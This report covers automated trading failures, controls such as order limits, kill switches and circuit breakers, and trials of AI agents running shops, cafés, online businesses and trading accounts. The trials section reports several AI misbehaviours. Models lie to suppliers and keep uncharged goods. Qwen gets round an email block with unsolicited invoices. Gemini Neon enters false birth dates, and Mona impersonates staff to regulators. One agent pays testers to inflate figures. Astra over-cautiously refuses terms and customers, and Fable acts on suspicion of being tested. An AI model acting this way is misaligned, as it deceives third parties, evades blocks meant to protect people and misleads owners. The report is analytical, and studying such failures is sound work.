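| Flash Crash | A large automated sale when buyers were scarce | The exchange's software | A five-second pause | 13 minutes to the pause |
| Knight Capital | Old code on one server | Senior staff | Staff, after a failed repair | 45 minutes |
| Zillow | Forecasts that were too high, and rapid buying | Management, as resale prices weakened | Closing the business | Months |
| Citigroup | A number in the wrong box | The trader | Automated controls, then the trader | 14 minutes |

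The cases mix human and machine errors. People installed Knight's code badly and chose the pace of Zillow's purchases, while a program turned the Citigroup trader's mistake into sales. How quickly each firm recovered depended much more on its controls than on whether a person or a program made the first mistake.

### Smaller failures came first

Both Knight and Citigroup had received warnings. In October 2011, Knight used made-up data in a disaster recovery test, and one desk's software was still using that data when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not have revealed a missing one.

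Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a botched trade in May 2018. An exchange had rejected a pair of matching buy and sell orders as too large, and staff sent part of the buy order again without the sell order, partly because their monitoring screen listed alerts in sequence instead of putting the largest first. The PRA says it repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls between 2018 and 2022 and that Citigroup's own auditors also found weaknesses. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors listed, but a trader could still dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

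Firms that correct a fault in minutes may take years to correct the conditions that allowed it. A new limit in the software would protect every later order, but someone has to decide to add it. Citigroup added a limit on the total value of an order at its New York desk in 2013, but did not add one in London until eleven days after the accident.

### Order limits

An order limit blocks an order before it reaches the market, so it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time, but what it catches depends on how it is set. Citigroup's London system blocked any order in a single stock above $2 billion. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each, which was far too large but well under the limit. The $4 billion limit that Citigroup applied to whole baskets in New York would have stopped the entire basket.

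Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended selling in a share once its price had moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the mistake, the control suspended only eight orders. Since the Nordic indices fell between 6.5% and 8%, the old threshold would probably have caught many more.

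Tighter limits block some good orders, but warnings that traders can override are a weak compromise. A trader who sees harmless warnings every day learns to dismiss them, and this trader had to find the few important lines among 711 lines of warnings. After the accident, Citigroup cut the limit on each share order from $2 billion to $250 million, which still allowed a sale several times as large as the one the trader had intended.

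### Kill switches

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, argues that trading programs based on neural networks need automatic stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch to shut them down, because nobody can fully predict how such programs will behave or adapt. Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and a former trader, also suggests having a neural network search for trading ideas while a simpler, more predictable program does the trading, a cautious arrangement that he understands some firms already use.

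Knight's staff lacked clear guidance on when to use such a switch. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs a firm $100,000 in lost business, a real fault costs $10 million a minute, and staff need five minutes to find out which it is. Waiting risks $50 million, so the firm should shut down before investigating whenever the chance of a real fault is above 0.2%. Few people would use the switch on such weak evidence, especially if a manager might blame them for the lost $100,000, so it makes sense to set an automatic trigger in advance.

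A kill switch leaves existing positions in place, however. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to undo billions of dollars of unwanted trades. Switching off a program can even increase risk if part of the program's job is to reduce it.

### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

Circuit breakers protect a whole market from a mistake that a firm's own controls missed. The Flash Crash is some evidence that they work, since futures recovered after trading in them was paused, while shares that weren't paused kept falling. But this is one event, and futures and shares differed in other ways that day.

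American exchanges soon added trading pauses for individual shares. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) reports that the first version stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% within five minutes. About 30 such shares had fallen that far on the day of the crash. The new rules didn't prevent another flash crash on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Pauses may have added to the confusion, because dealers struggle to price a fund when some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

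A limit on each share can also fail to catch a fall that affects all of them, just as Citigroup's limits on each order failed to catch an enormous basket. BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that in 2022 the Stockholm exchange could pause trading in individual shares, each with its own threshold. If a share's threshold is 10%, an 8% fall does not trigger a pause, even if every other share falls 8% in the same minute. After the crash, Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's markets regulator, said the design of circuit breakers might deserve discussion, according to Euronews (2022).

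The best-known objection is that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares this afternoon, and the market will close for the day if it falls by 7%. Once it has fallen by 6%, she may sell immediately in case she can't later. If many investors do the same, the fall soon reaches 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect, though it said the breaker wasn't the main reason for the fall. Chinese shares were already dropping for other reasons, so we can't tell how much further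 the rule pushed them.

The two limits were very close together, and the second one stopped investors from selling until the next day. A five-second pause gives investors much less reason to rush to sell, because they can sell again almost at once. It gives programs plenty of time to send new orders, but it is too short for a person to work out what has happened. A market where agents trade might need a short automatic pause first, and a longer one if prices keep falling.

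### Why approval may not be the answer

In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden doubted that people could approve every agent action and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) saw the remark about rules as a possible change of course, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations that could show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

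The Citigroup case supports Breeden's doubt about human approval. The trader had two chances to cancel the order and approved it both times. A third request for confirmation would probably have changed little. The trader found the mistake eleven minutes later by looking at a different screen with a clear idea of what it should show. People may therefore be more useful when they compare results with an independent figure than when they approve actions one by one.

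A market-wide stop for agents would be hard to design. Exchanges would need to know which orders come from agents, and they generally don't. A stop would also remove the agents' buy orders. In 2010 prices collapsed partly because buyers had disappeared, so a stop that removed half the remaining buyers could make a fall worse. A limit on how fast agents may sell, like the one in Kohli's simulations, avoids part of this problem because it lets them keep buying.

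### The days that leave no record

Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022) write that flash events, in which prices move sharply and quickly recover without major economic news, became more common over the previous decade. We can't tell from these events alone whether automation made markets less reliable overall, since trading also changed over that time. We would need to know how many orders programs handled without trouble and how often people made comparable mistakes doing the same work by hand.

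Safeguards that work leave little public record. If Citigroup's London desk had had New York's limit, the software would have cancelled the whole order at 8:56, the trader would have typed it again and no regulator would have written about it. Published cases therefore come mostly from firms whose controls were missing or badly set, and they make controls in general look weaker than they are. Slow human mistakes are also missing, because no single event prompts an inquiry. For example, a shopkeeper who charges too little for coffee for ten years may lose a large share of her profit without anyone investigating.

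Even a loss as large as Knight's doesn't show that automation was a bad decision. Suppose a router earns its owner $1 million more each trading day than staff could earn without it, and fails once at a cost of $460 million. The extra earnings cover that loss in 460 trading days, or a little under two years. The router is an excellent investment for the firm if such failures happen once in twenty years, and a terrible one if they happen every year. The SEC's order gives the cost of one failure but not how often such failures happen, because nobody investigated the other brokers whose routers worked normally that morning.

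## Trials of AI agents running businesses and trading accounts

The field experiments inside firms tested narrow decisions at companies that already had products and customers. Running a business takes hundreds of different decisions, and an early mistake can spoil many later decisions. Since 2025, several companies have given LLM agents a starting budget, first in simulations and then with real money, and measured what was left at the end. These trials come closer to testing full delegation than any other evidence, but they are small and very few include people for comparison.

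### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year, so unsold stock does not count. Andon Labs mainly tests models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

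These were the leading scores in late September 2026, with the developer's charge for running the model where Andon Labs reported it:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

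The balances don't include the cost of the model. Subtracting it shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, which is well within the margin of error.

The only human score comes from the original Vending-Bench, which had different rules from the new version. The software vendor IntuitionLabs gives the score as $844, far below what several models earned. It came from one person who played for about five hours, so it is a poor guide to what an experienced shopkeeper would earn. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy in the new version would make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the best model's balance.

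Newer models don't always score higher. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable remembered the paper about the test and suspected all year that everything was part of it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable assumed it was a trap. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly right, because Andon Labs had programmed suppliers to cheat and go bankrupt. With a real wholesaler, the same model might have ordered more.

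Some models also earned money by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about a fifth lower than those it had really paid. In another run, it claimed to have a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and a new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score doesn't require it. The test may also overstate the profit from lying, because real suppliers might find out and stop offering good terms.

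*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) describes an earlier simulation that did include human players. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, run a simulated car company. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game and beat the best of them on nearly every measure. But the game's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students, because the model coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic's collapse in demand. This fits the theory that software does worst in conditions unlike those in its records, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

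Vending-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can find customers, which is one of the hardest parts of starting a business. A formula generates the customers from the weekday, season, weather and price.

### The office shop that stopped losing money

Project Vend, which began in March 2025, put an AI agent in charge of a small business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on a version of Claude. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. Over about a month, the business's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800.

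Claudius made basic mistakes. Employees asked for tungsten cubes, and it sold them for less than it had paid. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

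For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better records of its customers, its stock and what each item had cost. It also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because so much changed at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

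Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it helped little and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a similar machine, journalists persuaded the agents to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and the shop lost over $1,000. A business that makes a profit with friendly customers may fail when customers try to exploit it.

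### A café in Stockholm

On 18 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Mona applied for permits, arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas.

Andon Labs put Google's Gemini in charge of a café, which by mid-May had taken in about $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) described the AI as driving the café out of business. Three days later, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported takings of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks.

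Both headlines claimed more than the figures supported. AJC (2026) reported that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks. If that came out of the budget, it explains most of the missing money, and the café may get it back. Unusual deals also inflated the early takings. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

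The AI-run café in Stockholm did worse over time. In the spring, it had an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

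On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. But ten customers spending $8 each would bring in only $80, and a human manager in Stockholm would cost far more than that. The café's main problem is that hardly anyone buys coffee there. Many of the first visitors probably came to see the AI, and the novelty would have worn off under any manager. Still, Mona apparently didn't use those weeks to win regulars, as a good manager would have.

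### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay, and has promised that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone".

In August, news spread that the agent had dismissed a human worker, though given Andon Labs' promise, it is unclear how much of this was the agent's decision. BFM.ru's *ИИ-модель, управляющая розничным магазином, уволила работника-человека* (2026) concluded that agents can't yet manage a business by themselves. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026) gave a more mixed account of such experiments, in which agents had logistical successes and found clever ways around bureaucracy but made mistakes about the physical world and understood business poorly.

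### Seven agents and no customers

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave each of seven models $300, a Mac, a bank account, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Unlike agents running a shop or café, these models had no passers-by to sell to.

None of the agents earned any money, apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost Bottleneck Labs around $2,800 more.

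Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checks software projects for faults, and emailed the owners of public projects. When email providers blocked it for sending too much, it sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing, reasoning that the payment company would deliver them even though its own emails were blocked. Grok, which was selling help with CVs, sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices after it reached its own email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided all the invoices.

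The agents sent 2,797 emails, but their paid advertisements appeared only 76 times and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Even a good website that sells to 4% of its visitors would make no sales from 11 visitors 64% of the time. The trial therefore shows that the agents couldn't attract customers, but it gives very little evidence about whether their products were worth buying.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

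In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three of the newest models had a better start. Each ran five online businesses of its own invention for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

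All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

(Spending here is the loss plus the revenue. It leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.)

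All three models did worse than an agent that left the money in the bank would have. Astra ranked first because it did the least. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, refused to agree to websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly.

Doing nothing can be a good decision if the agent has evidence that every business would fail. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs judged Astra's conclusion to be based more on pessimism than on data. If a click on an advertisement costs $2.50, $65 buys 26 clicks. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales. At that rate, 26 clicks would bring no sale 64% of the time, so an agent could learn very little from spending $65 on one business.

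Fable's results are more useful to someone who wants to build a business. It sold $316 worth of reports that builders need for energy permits and $338 worth of funeral programmes printed the same day, so people will pay for both. Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At that rate and the same average price, Fable would have made about 26 sales worth roughly $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. If the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver, it would have nearly broken even before counting the cost of the model.

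The ranking is uncertain. If Astra and Fable were equally good, a gap at least as large as theirs would arise about one time in four with five businesses each. The gap between Astra and Neon is harder to attribute to chance, since one at least that large would arise about one time in 60 if those two were equally good.

The models also differed in honesty. Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. A ranking by profit doesn't measure honesty, even though a false statement on a form can cost the owner far more than $1,000.

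### Trading accounts

A trading agent doesn't have to find customers, because it can always buy or sell at the market price. Researchers knew what a share was worth in the simulated asset markets, but in contests with real money they can measure only profit.

In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, which began in October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together, the six accounts lost about 28%.

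The models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies the effects of luck as well as skill. If a trader borrows enough to hold assets worth ten times its own money, a 3% price move changes its account by 30%. If six traders had no skill and each typically gained or lost 30% over the contest, the best of them would be up by about 38% on average. Qwen's 22% gain is therefore no evidence of trading skill.

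In a second round late that year, the models traded American shares, and an experimental version of Grok won with an average gain of about 12%. The earlier Grok had lost nearly half its money, but the model, the market and the rules had all changed, so the two results can't show that Grok had learned to trade. A contest lasting years, through rising and falling markets, would be a better test, but developers would have replaced every model in it by the time it ended.

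### How the agents failed to correct course

Mona lost track of earlier orders and repeated them when they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a large language model can process at once. The café, which had only a handful of staff, ended up with 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

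A 1990s shop till with a fixed reordering rule would have avoided the repeated orders, because the rule checks the stock count before ordering. An agent can use a stock count too. Claudius did better once it had good stock records, which suggests that much of this problem comes from the tools a model is given.

Some of the other mistakes would have happened even with better records. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using an oven in which the eggs would probably have exploded. To deal with fresh tomatoes going off, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison 2026). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They saw at once what was wrong, but by then Mona had spent the money. Requiring a barista to approve any new product would have taken a few minutes a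 week and let the staff object before Mona placed the order.

Qwen noticed that its plan was failing, but it treated the block on its emails as a delivery problem rather than a sign that it was bothering people, and it looked for another way to reach them. It considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was legitimate. Bottleneck Labs eventually stopped Qwen because recipients complained. More capable reasoning doesn't automatically help, since an agent can use it to justify the next attempt.

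Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the agent had the opposite fault and made too many corrections. It took over an existing phone app with 61 users, changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, and finally made the app free. The app gained five users and no new revenue that day, so the agent had almost no evidence of whether any of the prices was right. The program that changed the price of wine every hour but received sales figures only at closing time made the same mistake. The agent also paid testers to buy the app, which would have made its figures look better without improving the business.

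During that trial, the web browser used up the computer's memory and froze the agent for three hours. Its records show no sign that it noticed. A frozen agent can't detect that it has stopped, so its owner needs a separate alarm.

Other agents stopped on purpose. Almost all of the seven agents in the later Bottleneck Labs trial slept most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 of the 72 hours. Waiting makes sense if an agent expects replies. It also saves the cost of running the model, and it was better than sending invoices to strangers. But the agents' instructions were to make as much money as possible, and Muse slept through more than half of the time it could have used to try something else.

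### More agents, less responsibility

Firms often respond to a manager's mistakes by having someone else check the work, and agent designers do the same. The AI chief executive in Project Vend was meant to impose discipline, but it mostly approved what Claudius proposed.

One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. If Claudius relies on its chief executive to catch a bad deal, and the chief executive relies on Claudius to have checked the costs, neither checks them. The larger teams of agents in *Worse Together* often stalled, perhaps because each agent left the work to the others.

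A café owner could make one agent responsible for checking every order against the stock list, instead of asking five agents to look out for mistakes. This would probably prevent duplicate orders, which any agent could catch if checking were its job. It would help less with orders like the one for eggs, because an agent that doesn't see the problem will approve them.

People also leave problems for one another to handle. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the 97 emails that preceded its losses. A team of agents might still fail more often than a team of people, because copies of one model tend to miss the same problems.

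### What people would have done with the same money

Most of these trials have no human comparison group, so the agents' seemingly poor record doesn't show that people would do better. Few people could invent a business, build a website and make a profit within 77 hours either. Even if one in ten such businesses made a profit in that time, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 15 did.

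Healthy new businesses also start at a loss. A café that spends $15,000 on opening and then makes a profit of $1,500 a month is still $13,500 down after its first month and takes ten months to break even. About a fifth of new US businesses close within a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mona's results in May were therefore weak evidence against it. Its results in November are stronger evidence, because by then the café had been open for nearly seven months and its number of customers had fallen.

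Some of the failures had little to do with decisions. In the 24-hour trial, software that blocks automated visitors kept the agent off websites where a human founder could have advertised. A fault in the bank's system also kept the agent from reading its own payment card's security code, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested for this. A person with the same plan might have found customers. These obstacles matter to an owner choosing between an agent and a person today, but they matter less for predicting what agents will do once banks and advertising sites give them access.

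Other features of the trials favored the agents. Curious visitors came to the café because an AI ran it, and baristas quietly worked around its mistakes, once by coming in on a day off to receive a 5 a.m. delivery. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, which could have caused much more trouble for a small business without a research company behind it.

A fair comparison should also include the cost of the AI models and of the owner's time. Andon Labs left out the cost of its models, and owners usually leave their own time out of their accounts. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs cost about $400 each for 72 hours. A person who worked half of those hours at $20 an hour might also have sold nothing, and would have cost $720.

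Nearly all of these trials come from companies that sell tests of AI agents, and unusual anecdotes, such as those about eggs and rubber gloves, attract attention. Bottleneck Labs published the full records of its seven runs, so outsiders can check whether the anecdotes are typical. Andon Labs is also developing what ZenML calls "digital clones", simulations that start from a copy of a real business at a particular moment. Researchers could use a clone of the café to rerun the same week many times with different models. They could also have experienced café managers run it and compare their results with Mona's, a comparison the trial has lacked, although the simulated customers' behavior would still be a guess.

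A simpler trial could give 100 people and 100 agents $1,000 each in real money and the same rules, choose the product for each at random, and let them trade for six months. If the two groups' average losses differed by $100 and individual results varied as much as Fable's did, the trial would very probably detect the difference. It would cost $200,000 in starting capital, plus wages and the cost of the models.
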